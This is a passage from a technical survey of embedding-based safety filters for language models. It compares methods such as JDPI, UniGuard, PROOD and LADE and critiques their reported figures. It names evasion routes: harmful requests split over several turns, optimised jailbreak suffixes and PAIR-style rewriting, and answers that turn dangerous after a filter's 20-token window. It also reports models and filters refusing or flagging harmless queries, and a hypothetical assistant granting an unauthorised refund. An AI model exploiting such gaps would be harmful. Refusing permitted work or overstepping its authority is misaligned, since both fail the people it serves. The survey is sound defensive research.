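JDPI did far better than Llama Guard 3, its outside baseline, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99 against 0.65 to 0.73. But the comparison favored JDPI, because it was trained on examples from whichever collection it was tested on, while Llama Guard 3 was not trained on any of the four.

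A fairer test is to train JDPI on one collection and apply it to another without adjustment. Across the 12 possible transfers between four collections, JDPI missed an average of 26% of harmful texts and flagged 33% of benign ones. When it was trained and tested on WildGuardMix, those rates were 7% and 5%. It missed the most harmful prompts, 58%, when it was trained on BeaverTails and tested on WildJailbreak. Part of the loss may come from a different definition of harm, since BeaverTails labels depend on answers.

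Even these averages overstate how well JDPI transfers to new collections. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts, so the two transfers between them tested JDPI partly on texts it had already seen in training. Only those two transfers had accuracy above 90%. The other ten averaged 68%, and JDPI had a higher AUROC than Llama Guard in six of them. Its large lead over Llama Guard therefore depended heavily on training with the collection it was tested on.

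JDPI's mean accuracy over all 12 transfers was 71.9%, compared with 70.3% for the classifier. Qiu and Li take this as a sign that prototypes handle unfamiliar data better. Nearly all of the difference comes from the three transfers that started from TomGibbs, in which the classifier flagged 72% to 91% of benign texts. In the other nine, JDPI led by only about 0.2 points on average. JDPI also missed 26% of harmful texts, compared with 17% for the classifier, but raised fewer false alarms.

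#### Conversations with several turns

An attacker can spread a request over several messages so that no single message looks harmful. Qiu and Li replayed 896 conversations from TomGibbs one user message at a time and counted a conversation as blocked if the filter flagged any message. The filter's thresholds came from tests on complete single prompts.

JDPI was 77% accurate when it scored each message alone and 89% accurate when it scored the message together with all the user's earlier ones. With the full history, it missed 4% of harmful conversations and blocked 22% of benign ones. It blocked none of the 168 completely benign conversations but 45% of the 160 that used harmful vocabulary for a harmless purpose.

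The classifier flagged every conversation, so its accuracy was 63%, the share of conversations that were harmful. This is weak evidence about prototypes in general, because the outcome changed with the stage of training. JDPI also flagged every conversation after the first phase, but most of its false alarms disappeared as its threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.60 over five further rounds. In the fourth of those rounds, the classifier was more accurate than JDPI (88% against 83%). A threshold set on complete prompts can be badly wrong for a conversation, because every extra turn is another chance for a false alarm.

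### UniGuard: the same case in different formats

While JDPI pulls together all texts with the same label, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, pull together only different versions of the same case. They started from a small safety classifier that did well on single prompts but often failed when the same kind of harm appeared in another format, such as the log of an AI agent using tools. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety collections as conversations, logs of a single agent and logs of several agents working together.

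UniGuard uses the supervised contrastive loss but restricts the set of positives, P(i), to texts with the same label from the same case. The loss therefore pushes apart two unsafe texts about different cases. The model also trains on a classification loss and on a calibration loss, which keeps its confidence in line with its accuracy. A linear classifier makes the final decision, so UniGuard tests how contrastive training changes the embeddings, not whether distance alone can detect harm.

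On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, UniGuard's F1 averaged 68.7. Without the contrastive loss, it averaged 48.2, a drop of 20.5 points. When neither version used the calibration loss, the drop was 13.5 points. On ordinary queries, taken from four standard collections of single prompts, the fully trained UniGuard scored within about one point of the classifier it started from.

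Pham and colleagues also tried replacing the contrastive loss with losses based on prototypes. F1 averaged 65.6 with prototypes for each case, but only 49.6 with prototypes for just the two labels, which is hardly better than using no contrastive loss. Keeping different harms distinguishable during training seems to matter, at least for unfamiliar formats.

### What an encoder loses by learning known harms

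A loss based only on labels does nothing to preserve differences between texts with the same label. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, class collapse, in which every text with the same label ends up at the same point. The supervised loss on its own is lowest exactly when this happens. Collapse doesn't hurt performance on the training labels, but it removes differences that a later task may need. Lee and colleagues mix in a second loss, which pulls each example towards an altered copy of itself and pushes it away from all others, including those with the same label. They work out how much of the second loss is enough to prevent collapse.

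After training on WildGuardMix, JDPI's encoder separated harmful from benign texts with a silhouette score of 0.91, which means that texts were typically about ten times closer to their own class than to the other. The score for clusters within the harmful class was only 0.22, so the encoder kept little of the separation between topics that a general-purpose encoder would show.

Qiu and Li tried to restore some of that structure by also training the encoder to separate harmful clusters from one another. The score within the harmful class rose to 0.89, but the score between harmful and benign fell to 0.47. JDPI's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961, and on BeaverTails from 0.877 to 0.833. The test texts in this comparison came from the same collection as the training texts, where losing topic distinctions does the least damage.

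Training the encoder this way is more likely to cause problems when a new kind of harm appears. Suppose the risky training examples concern burglary and fraud, and the safe ones include many questions about plumbing. The trained encoder might then place a query about contaminating a town's water supply among the safe texts. With a general-purpose encoder, a developer could add a few examples of the new harm and expect similar queries to lie near them. But if training has pulled all the safe texts into one tight group, the new examples would lie close to everything else in it, and the filter would start flagging harmless plumbing questions.

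Labels for specific concepts may preserve more information than a binary label does. Latent Guard was trained to match prompts with concepts. Its AUROC was still between 0.91 and 0.94 for 145 concepts absent from training, after Liu and colleagues added them to the list of concepts it checks for. They also trained a classifier with the same architecture to output only "safe" or "unsafe". On two outside collections of image prompts, Latent Guard classified 79% and 70% correctly, compared with 74% and 65% for the binary classifier. However, someone has to add each new concept to the list. With only half of the original concepts listed, Latent Guard's accuracy on the first collection fell from 79% to 60%.

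An encoder can also learn to recognise the source of a text instead of its harmfulness. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) showed this with linear classifiers on a language model's hidden states. AUROC was 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same collections, but 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of training. Many of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could infer the label from the collection, and a separate classifier identified the collection 96.6% of the time. Contrastive training on such data can learn the same shortcut, because pulling together texts with the same label also pulls together texts from the same source. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identified each collection, but none closed the gap.

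## Comparing the distributions of queries and responses

The filters described so far compare a query with other queries. Some methods also embed the model's responses, because any harm comes from the response. This makes several comparisons possible, and they are easy to confuse because papers describe them in similar words.

| Comparison | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| One query with its own response | How far does the answer lie from the question? |
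| A set of queries with a set of responses | Do questions and answers lie in different parts of the space? |
| The responses to one query with the responses to another | Does the model treat the two queries alike? |
| A query and its response with stored pairs | Does this exchange look more like known risky exchanges or known safe ones? |

Only the comparison with stored pairs directly supports a judgement about risk, because someone has labelled those pairs. The other comparisons measure a difference, and a developer still has to find out what a large difference means.

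### Three distances between sets

The simplest way to compare two sets of embeddings is to measure the distance between their means, but this ignores spread. The sets {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} both have a mean of 0, though they have no point in common. Energy distance takes the spread into account:

energy distance = 2 × mean ‖x − y‖ − mean ‖x − x′‖ − mean ‖y − y′‖

Here x and x′ range over one set, and y and y′ over the other. Suppose two queries have the one-number embeddings 0 and 1, and two responses have 3 and 4. The distances between queries and responses are 3, 4, 2 and 3, with a mean of 3. The distances among the queries are 0, 1, 1 and 0, counting each query's distance to itself, so their mean is 0.5. The same goes for the responses. The energy distance is therefore 2(3) − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5. For {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} it is 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.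 (When the points are a small sample from a larger population, statisticians often leave out each point's distance to itself, which would give 4 here instead of 5.)

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a measure of similarity in place of distance:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

A common choice for k is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when x and y are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With 2σ² = 1, the queries and responses in the example have an MMD² of 1.36. If the responses lay at 30 and 31 instead, MMD² would be 1.37, while the energy distance would rise from 5 to 59. MMD with this k hardly changes once the two sets are clearly apart, so its usefulness depends on how well σ suits the data.

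Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the points of the other. For the sets {0, 1} and {3, 4}, moving 0 to 3 and 1 to 4 gives an average of 3, and no other pairing gives a lower average.

None of these distances depends on which response belongs to which query. If a model answered a question about soup with instructions for picking locks, and a question about locks with a soup recipe, the distances would be the same as if the two responses were swapped, because both sets would contain the same points.

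### A gap between questions and answers is normal

An energy distance of 5 between queries and responses does not by itself indicate risk. Questions are usually shorter than answers and phrased as requests rather than statements, so an encoder may place the two apart even when they share a topic. If harmless cooking questions also lie at a distance of 5 from their answers, the same distance for questions about burglary is not unusual. A developer needs a benign baseline like this, preferably from the same model and with texts of similar length.

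It is also hard to predict whether risk increases or decreases the gap. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" may be far from a question about burglary, whereas detailed instructions stay on the subject and so could be closer to the question, despite being more dangerous.

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, builds a baseline for comparing one query with its response. The work concerns hallucinations, which are false statements by a language model, rather than risky queries. Let q and r be the embeddings of a question and its answer, both scaled to length 1. The shift from question to answer has the direction

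δ = (r − q) / ‖r − q‖

Marín averages these directions over pairs with verified answers and scores a new pair by the cosine between its δ and the average. A low score means the answer has moved in an unusual direction.

The method can't detect a wrong answer that is worded like a right one. In Marín's example, a question about the capital of Australia, the shift from question to answer should be about the same for "Sydney" as for "Canberra", since both are Australian cities. Marín tested this on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, each with a true answer and a common misconception. The method's AUROC was 0.535, close to guessing. Cosine similarity between question and answer did worse than guessing, at 0.365, because the false answers tended to lie closer to the questions. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers were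 longer and more cautious.

The same limit probably applies to risk. Two answers about a medicine could differ only in whether the dose is safe, and the shift from the question's embedding to the answer's would be almost the same for both.

Marín's results also give a reason to distrust tests on made-up examples, since a filter can do well on them by detecting how they were made. In a popular benchmark where a language model had invented the false answers, the true answer was closer to the question than the false one in 88% to 97% of pairs, depending on the encoder. When a person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, the true answer was closer in only 69% to 78% of pairs. One person gave all those answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

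### PROOD: comparing a pair with stored pairs

A response can show what an ambiguous query means. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example "How can I kill a child", which could be a violent request or a programmer's question about a child process (a program started by another program). If the model answers with a command for stopping a process, the query was almost certainly harmless. Tint's filter, also called PROOD, therefore embeds both the query and the response.

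To set up PROOD, a developer supplies a label such as "harmful or illegal". The language model Llama 3 writes 200 queries that fit the label and 200 that don't. Each query must contain a word picked at random from a list of 1,000 common words, which keeps the queries varied. Llama 3 then answers all 400. An encoder taken from Llama 3 turns each query and each response into a list of d numbers, and PROOD joins each query's list with its response's list into a single vector Z of 2d numbers.

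PROOD then fits one Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the pairs that fit the label and another to the pairs that don't. The score for a new pair is a log-likelihood ratio:

Λ(Z) = log [ p₊(Z) / p₋(Z) ]

where p₊ and p₋ are the two bell curves. It is positive when the pair is more typical of the label than of the other examples.

A full covariance matrix for these vectors would have more than 8 million entries, far too many to estimate from 200 examples. Tint tried a full matrix and got an F1 of 0 on all three benchmarks. PROOD keeps only the variance of each number and the covariance between matching numbers, such as the tenth number of the query and the tenth of the response. Λ is then a sum of d terms, each of which depends on just two numbers.

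The covariances allow PROOD to detect a combination that neither text would give away alone. Suppose that in one dimension, the query's number and the response's number each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, among risky and safe pairs alike. Neither number is any use by itself. But suppose the correlation between them is 0.8 among risky pairs and −0.8 among safe ones. If both numbers are 1 for a new pair, then

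Λ = ½ × [ (1 + 1 + 1.6)/0.36 − (1 + 1 − 1.6)/0.36 ] = ½ × (10 − 1.11) = 4.44

The pair is about 85 times as likely under the risky curve as under the safe one.

PROOD recalculates Λ after each new token of the answer, and flags the exchange as soon as Λ exceeds log(0.99/0.01), or 4.60, which corresponds to a probability of 99%. If Λ falls below −4.60, it accepts the exchange. It also accepts any exchange that is still undecided after 20 tokens, so an answer that starts harmlessly and becomes dangerous later would pass.

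The table shows F1 scores. The TrustLLM queries, unlike those in AdvBench and OR-Bench, are for tasks a model can't do without outside tools, such as reporting today's weather, so they test a different use of the method.

| Method | AdvBench | OR-Bench | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROOD | 0.934 | 0.927 | 0.987 |
| PROOD with a simpler scoring rule | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.958 |
| COOD, an earlier method, on queries only | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.943 |
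| GPT-4 as a classifier | 0.784 | 0.911 | 0.805 |
| Cosine distance | 0.731 | 0.744 | 0.692 |

PROOD's large lead over cosine distance on AdvBench may be only weak evidence that responses help. The cosine method also used generated examples, but it scored a text by its average distance to all of them, which has the same weakness as using a single prototype. The simpler scoring rule gives much more weight to the closest examples, and that alone brought F1 to 0.922. COOD, which embeds only the query, gives a better hint of what responses add. It trailed the simpler rule by about 5 points on AdvBench and 2 on OR-Bench. Testing PROOD without responses would have shown how much they contribute, but Tint did not do this.

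Some of the figures for the other methods also contradict each other. On AdvBench, cosine distance has an FPR@95 of 9.7%. Any detector that catches 95% of attacks at that false-alarm rate must have an AUROC of at least about 0.86 (0.95 × 0.903), but the paper reports 0.80. COOD's figures conflict in the same way, so PROOD's exact lead is uncertain.

The safe queries in the AdvBench test were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell from requests for help with a crime. OR-Bench is harder because its safe queries are borderline, and PROOD beat GPT-4 by less than 2 points on it. Refusals may also have helped PROOD, since Llama 3 declines many harmful requests and a refusal is easy to recognise from its first few words. PROOD could therefore be most reliable on queries that the model would have refused anyway, where a filter is least useful. Separate results for the harmful queries that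 the model answered would show whether this is so.

### Following the text from token to token

A single embedding for a whole response discards the order in which the text developed. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, keep the order by treating the text as a moving point. Each token has an embedding, and a matrix A predicts the next embedding from the current one. They fit four such matrices, for safe queries, unsafe queries, safe responses and unsafe responses. (They first add extra numbers calculated from each embedding, so that a matrix can capture patterns that aren't straight lines.)

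A new exchange counts as unsafe if the unsafe matrices predict it better. The score is

score = √(sum of squared errors, unsafe matrices) − √(sum of squared errors, safe matrices)

Suppose a response has three tokens with the embeddings 1, 0.6 and 0.3. If the safe rule is "halve the number", it predicts 0.5 and 0.3 for the second and third tokens, so its errors are 0.1 and 0. If the unsafe rule is "double the number", it predicts 2 and 1.2, so its errors are 1.4 and 0.9. The score is √(1.96 + 0.81) − 0.1 = 1.56, which is positive, so the response looks safe.

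Akrout and colleagues want to catch exchanges in which the query and response each look harmless but are harmful together. In their example, a customer asks a support assistant about a missing parcel, and the assistant grants a $250 refund that nobody has authorised. But the score adds the squared errors for the query to those for the response, with no term linking the two, so it is positive whenever the safe matrices predict both texts better. The method could catch the refund only if the encoder processed the two texts together, so that the query affected the embeddings of the response.

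The results fit this reading, since adding the query made little difference. On BeaverTails, with an encoder from the Qwen family, Akrout and colleagues got these figures:

| Texts | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 73.1% | 71.0% |
| Response only | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| Both | 80.0% | 78.4% |

These figures imply that roughly 56% of the exchanges were unsafe, so flagging every exchange would give an F1 of about 72%. On Aegis, adding the query raised F1 from 72.1% to 73.8% with a Llama encoder but lowered it from 72.9% to 71.9% with the Qwen one. The 71% accuracy from queries alone may partly reflect which queries the collection contains, since *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* reports that query-only prediction of response safety falls to near chance on matched data.

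### Comparing the responses to different queries

A language model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so it can answer the same query in many ways. Several papers compare these response distributions. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) reported in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* that 10 sensitive queries were about as useful for telling models apart as 50 queries on unrelated subjects. This finding is easy to misread as evidence about risky queries, but it doesn't show whether a query is risky.

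The experiment used 50 versions of Llama 2, each with extra training on questions and answers from Yahoo. For half of them, the extra data included the topic "Politics & Government", which served as the sensitive information. The aim was to find out which versions had seen it. Each version answered the same m queries, and an encoder embedded the answers. The distance between versions i and j was

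D(i, j) = (1/m) × ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖

where Xᵢ has one row per query, containing the embedding of version i's answer. (With several answers per query, the row would contain their average.) A standard technique called multidimensional scaling then turns the table of distances into a map on which each version is a point. The data kernel perspective space is this map. Political queries separated the two groups of versions with about a fifth as many queries because the versions differed mainly in what they had learned about politics. The result doesn't show that political queries are risky, or that a risky query draws unusual answers.

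A follow-up, *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026), defines the distance between models using energy distance, which takes the full response distribution into account. However, its experiments set the models' randomness to zero, so each model gives a single answer to each query, and comparing two distributions amounts to measuring the distance between two points.

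The paper's main advance is a way to pick useful queries without knowing their subject. It selects queries that already-labeled models answer differently. Its choices matched the intended division of the queries about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a test of 120 company chatbots, a classifier using about ten of the chosen queries identified almost without error which chatbots had access to restricted documents. A developer could use this method to audit a model, but it doesn't score a user's query.

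#### Does the model treat two queries alike?

To learn about queries, a developer has to keep the model fixed and vary the query. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test that does this. The model answers an original query and a second query k times each. The test computes the cosine similarities among the answers to the original query, and between those answers and the answers to the second query. If the model responds to both queries in the same way, the two sets of similarities should look the same. Comparing similarities avoids estimating a distribution over hundreds of dimensions, which would take far too many answers.

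The two collections will always differ a little by chance. The test therefore shuffles all 2k answers into two random groups and measures the difference again, many times over. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least as large a difference) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 4 out of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Shuffling needs no new answers from the model, and generating answers is the step that takes the most compute.

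A filter could use such a test to check whether a model responds to a new query as it does to a known risky one. But a small p-value shows only that the responses differ, which can result from trivial changes to the query. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, and it said yes 87.0% of the time. With full stops in "R.A." and, in one version of the question, "a great man" instead of "great", the share rose to 94.8%. With enough answers, a standard test will distinguish the two queries, though no user would consider them different.

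Acharyya and colleagues therefore compare a new query with a group of paraphrases instead of a single query. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, their statistic is

T = the smallest |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

where p̂ⱼ is the share of yes answers to paraphrase j and p̂′ is the share for the new query. If three paraphrases give 0.87, 0.91 and 0.95, a new query at 0.93 has a T of 0.02, which is probably harmless variation. A new query at 0.40 has a T of 0.47. Adding paraphrases isn't always an improvement, because with a fixed number of answers for each, one of the estimates is more likely to land near the new query's share by accident. The method doesn't yet cover longer answers.

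#### Rare harmful answers

Averaging the embeddings of several answers can hide a rare dangerous one. If a model refuses a query 14 times out of 15 and gives dangerous instructions the other time, the average lies close to the refusals. Sampling one answer would reveal the problem only 7% of the time. A developer would need to sample 44 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, since 1 − (14/15)⁴⁴ is about 0.95.

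One can examine the shape of the distribution instead of its average. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, collected 150 answers to each of 200 factual questions from ten small models. For each question, they measured the distances among the correct answers and among the false ones, then compared the two sets of distances using the Wasserstein distance. Correct answers lay closer together, presumably because there are more ways to be wrong. After someone labelled 30 to 50 of the answers, a classifier could label the rest with an F1 above 90%.

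Refusals and harmful answers might separate in a similar way, since refusals tend to resemble one another. Ricco and colleagues did not test this, and their models were not trained to refuse. Generating 150 answers per query is practical for studying a model in advance but not for checking live traffic.

### Using a response before the user sees it

A filter that has to act before the model starts writing has no response to analyze. Developers can work around this by using stored responses, a draft withheld from the user, or the probabilities for the first token.

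With stored responses, the developer runs the reference queries through the model in advance and records its responses. When a new query arrives, the filter embeds only the query, finds its nearest neighbours among the stored queries and looks up the model's responses to them. This adds almost no delay, but it relies on the model responding similarly to similar queries. The question about Fisher shows that even a trivial change can shift the responses somewhat, and attackers look for small changes that turn a refusal into an answer.

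A withheld draft is all or part of the model's real answer to the query, which the filter checks before the user sees anything. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter checked such drafts for borderline queries, while PROOD needs only the opening of the answer.

In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a Dartmouth College thesis, Xu tested whether the first eight tokens of a response are enough to tell a refusal from a harmful answer. Xu gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters 800 harmful queries, each with added text optimised to break the model's safety training. The model refused 752 and gave a harmful answer to 47. For each response, Xu averaged the hidden states of the first eight tokens and measured the mean distance from that average to the five nearest example refusals and to the five nearest example harmful answers.

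The harmful answers did not form a clear region of their own. On average, those in the test set were slightly closer to the stored refusals (a distance of 2.91) than to the stored harmful answers (2.98). The test refusals were much closer to the stored refusals, at an average distance of 1.33. The detector subtracts the distance to the harmful answers from the distance to the refusals. The result is close to 0 for a typical harmful answer but probably well below 0 for a typical refusal, which would explain how the AUROC could still be 0.96.

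That AUROC makes the detector look better than it is, because the test set had only 14 harmful answers against 226 refusals. The reported accuracy of 88.3% and F1 of 0.481 imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 but also flagged 27 refusals, so only about a third of its flags were correct. Flagging a refusal does little harm, since the user wasn't going to get an answer anyway. The small sample is a bigger weakness, because a few more harmful answers could change the result considerably. Xu also tried to predict the outcome from the query alone and describes this as still difficult, because the model has not yet begun to refuse or comply.

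#### LADE: the probabilities of the first token

Before writing the first token of an answer, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities give the exact distribution of the response's first token without sampling. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a filter called LADE. Even if a disguised request makes "Sure" the most likely first word, the probabilities of less likely words may resemble those for an openly harmful request.

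LADE averages each token's probability over 253 harmful queries and over a set of harmless ones, and keeps the 500 tokens with the largest difference. For a new query, it scales the probabilities of those 500 tokens to add up to 1. It then measures the query's average distance to the five nearest harmful reference queries and blocks the query if that distance is small enough. The reference set contains no safe queries, because their probabilities vary too much to form a compact group.

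With only the tokens "Sorry", "I" and "Here", a harmful reference query might have the values (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A disguised request at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is 0.14 away from it. A recipe request at (0, 0.1, 0.9) is 1.07 away and passes.

Lee and colleagues compared LADE, running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with two separate safety classifiers. The table shows the share of queries that each classified correctly. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it succeeds.

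| | LADE | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 96.2% | 99.8% | 93.1% |
| StrongReject, harmful queries | 97.1% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| PAIR attacks | 78.0% | 55.3% | 29.7% |
| Average of ten test sets | 96.9% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Time per query | 34 ms | 553 ms | 86 ms |

LADE is fast because the model has to process the query anyway. Its list of 500 tokens also worked on other models, after a step that matches tokens between different vocabularies. Across six models, accuracy averaged 96.6% over all 36 combinations of the model that supplied the list and the model that used it.

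The safe queries in the ten test sets were exam questions, everyday instructions and school mathematics, which are easy to recognise as safe. On 249 harmless XSTest queries that sound dangerous, LADE blocked 17 with Llama 3 and 89 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, even though it had used these queries to choose its tokens. It also barely protected one version of Gemma against an attack called AutoDAN, which succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts with LADE and 42 without any defence.

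Accuracy was highest, at 96.6%, with the first token's probabilities. It fell to 92.2% with the second token's and 84.5% with the third's, and combining all three was worse than using the first alone. Lee and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

This also means that LADE relies on the safety training it is supposed to back up. It caught 91% of AdvBench on the instruction-trained version of Gemma 7B, but none on the base version, which has not had that training. Instruction training also teaches a model to answer questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training. The results of LatentBiopsy, which uses hidden states, hardly changed when a model's ability to refuse was removed. A developer using LADE would need to retest it after any further training of the model.

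## When a harmless question shares its topic with a harmful one

A filter that measures distance to a sensitive topic assumes that queries near the topic are more likely to be risky. This is easy to defend when the safe queries are about unrelated topics, such as soup or Peru, but harder when they resemble harmful ones. "What's the best way of stealing a car in GTA 4?" is about a video game, but it differs by only three words from a request for help with a real theft. Matched pairs like this, with one harmful query and one harmless one, test the assumption directly. *Membrane* (2026) calls them the established way to find out whether a system refuses too much.

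### How close the two halves of a pair lie

XSTest contains 250 harmless queries of ten types and 200 harmful counterparts. In 2024, Kim and colleagues wrote the 50 missing counterparts and used their eleven encoders to measure the similarity between the two queries in each of the 250 pairs. The table gives the average similarity, normalised so that a random pair scores about 0 and identical texts score 1.

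| Type of pair | What separates the harmless query from the harmful one | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| History | asks for facts, not for a biased opinion | 0.637 |
| Context | concerns a safe setting, such as a game | 0.592 |
| Discrimination, group | names a nonsensical group | 0.531 |
| Definitions | asks what a word means | 0.520 |
| Privacy, fictional | concerns a made-up character | 0.503 |
| Target | concerns a fish, say, and not a human | 0.486 |
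| Homonyms | uses a word in its harmless sense | 0.419 |
| Privacy, public | concerns a public body or figure | 0.386 |
| Discrimination, action | names a nonsensical action | 0.371 |
| Figurative language | uses a violent word as a figure of speech | 0.359 |

In one of the history pairs, the first question is why Hitler attacked Poland and the second is why he was right to attack Poland. Only the second is a request for justification, but both are about the same man, country and war, and most of the encoders barely separated them. Pairs based on homonyms or figures of speech were easier to separate, because when a word's meaning changes, the subject usually changes too, and encoders learn to recognise subjects.

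If a filter scores a query by its similarity to the nearest stored example, a harmless question will score at least as high as its similarity to a stored harmful counterpart. At a normalised cutoff of 0.60, such a filter would flag the average history question whenever it had stored the harmful counterpart, and the average context question would only just pass.

Larger encoders did somewhat better. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 make five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts by changing a few words, then measured how similar the closest version was to the original. For the ST5 family, the average similarity fell from 0.682 with 110 million parameters to 0.596 with 4.9 billion, a small gain for a 44-fold increase in size. An encoder built on the language model Mistral had the lowest average, 0.571, but its advantage was uneven. It scored 0.429 on the context pairs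 and 0.654 on the history pairs, where it was slightly worse than the average encoder. All these prompts were short and in English.

### The same words with the opposite stance

A later test, in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026), covers two encoders that Kim and colleagues did not try. It concerns opinions on public questions rather than safety, but its examples resemble the Hitler pair. For each of 875 opinions, GPT-4o wrote one text with nearly the same words and the opposite stance, and another with the same stance in different words. An encoder passes if it places the original closer to the text with the same stance. The table also shows how often each encoder predicted which of two real statements a person would prefer. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

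| Encoder | Real statements | Rewritten opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |

Three of the four encoders tested did much worse than guessing on the rewritten opinions. Query filters use similar encoders. T3 uses e5-large-v2, JDPI starts from all-mpnet-base-v2, and Reflex-Guard uses a BGE encoder. The four tested encoders date from 2023 or earlier, so the newest ones may do better.

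Blair and colleagues explain the failure by splitting an embedding into a part that carries the stance and a part that carries everything else, including subject and wording. The two parts are at right angles, so the cosine is simply the sum of what each contributes. The same reasoning works for safety. Suppose a share w of an embedding's squared length reflects the user's purpose and the rest reflects the subject. Then

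- same subject, opposite purpose: cosine = (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w
- unrelated subject, same purpose: cosine = 0 + w = w

If w is 0.1, these come to 0.8 and 0.1, so the question about stealing cars in a game would lie far closer to real car theft than a request for help with fraud would. The order reverses only when w is greater than 1 − 2w, which happens when purpose accounts for more than a third of the squared length.

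The embedding may still contain the difference between the two questions, even if cosine similarity gives it too little weight. In one of Blair and colleagues' examples, an opinion had a similarity of 0.87 to its reversed version and 0.82 to a text that agreed with it. Retraining the encoder on rewritten opinions changed these to 0.79 and 0.81, so the agreeing text scored slightly higher. Using the original encoder but keeping only the directions that predicted people's votes on that topic gave −0.74 and 0.99. A developer with enough labelled queries on one sensitive topic might likewise learn a direction that separates asking about a crime from asking for help with it.

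### Filters that learn from look-alike queries

Learned filters can distinguish many harmless questions from the harmful ones they resemble, including on XSTest. T3 did little better than chance on that dataset, even though its task was easier. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.6% for a small trained classifier. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8% for a guard that reasons about the query before classifying it.

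Training a model to refuse harmful queries doesn't guarantee that it will answer harmless ones on the same topics. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with a built-in safety bit, a single yes-or-no signal that decides whether the model refuses. The model refused 99.5% of XSTest's harmful queries but answered only 32% of the harmless ones, a failure that testing on harmful queries alone would miss.

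LADE's results again depended on the answering model's training. Lee and colleagues found that LADE accepted 39% of the harmless XSTest queries with the base version of Gemma 7B, 86% with the instruction-trained version and 98% with the later Gemma 2 9B.

The training data has to include both harmless and harmful queries on the same topic. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a factual or historical question with a request for propaganda, incitement or similar content on the same topic. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) draws much the same distinction by telling a language model that a prompt about a sensitive topic is usually safe, while one that promotes or enables it is harmful.

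Even carefully matched prompts can differ in more than intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* draws on 155,769 harmless twins of harmful prompts, which are meant to differ from the originals only in intent. But the specification for each twin also names four to six real references, such as statutes, court cases or incidents, and uses the viewpoint of a defender or a scholar. If those features survive in the finished prompts, a classifier could learn to treat citations and a scholarly tone as signs that a prompt is safe.

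Developers can also add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to a reference set as they turn up. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) traces its filter's seven false alarms to technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter", a device that measures the heat given off by burning. The developers then added those prompts to the filter's safe examples. This fixes the terms they have already seen, but the filter may still flag harmless questions that use other technical terms.

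### Alarming words and dangerous answers

A query can sound dangerous and have a harmless answer, or the reverse. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, built a test that varies the two separately. Each request has a background sentence, which makes the wording sound alarming or innocent, and a question, which has either a dangerous answer or a safe one. An invented example about forged prescriptions shows the four combinations:

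| | Question with a dangerous answer: how to forge a prescription | Question with a safe answer: what the penalty for forgery is |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming background:** the user sells pills illegally | should refuse | should answer |
| **Innocent background:** the user trains pharmacists | should refuse | should answer |

Judging requests by their wording gives the right answer in two of the cells and the wrong one in the other two. The test has 150 groups of four requests, on 15 subjects from gene editing to anonymous payments. GPT-4o wrote them, and people selected the best.

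Wu and colleagues measured two errors in 12 language models. When a model refused the dangerous question with the alarming background, they counted how often it answered the same question with the innocent background. When a model answered the safe question with the innocent background, they counted how often it refused the same question with the alarming background. The table shows six of the models.

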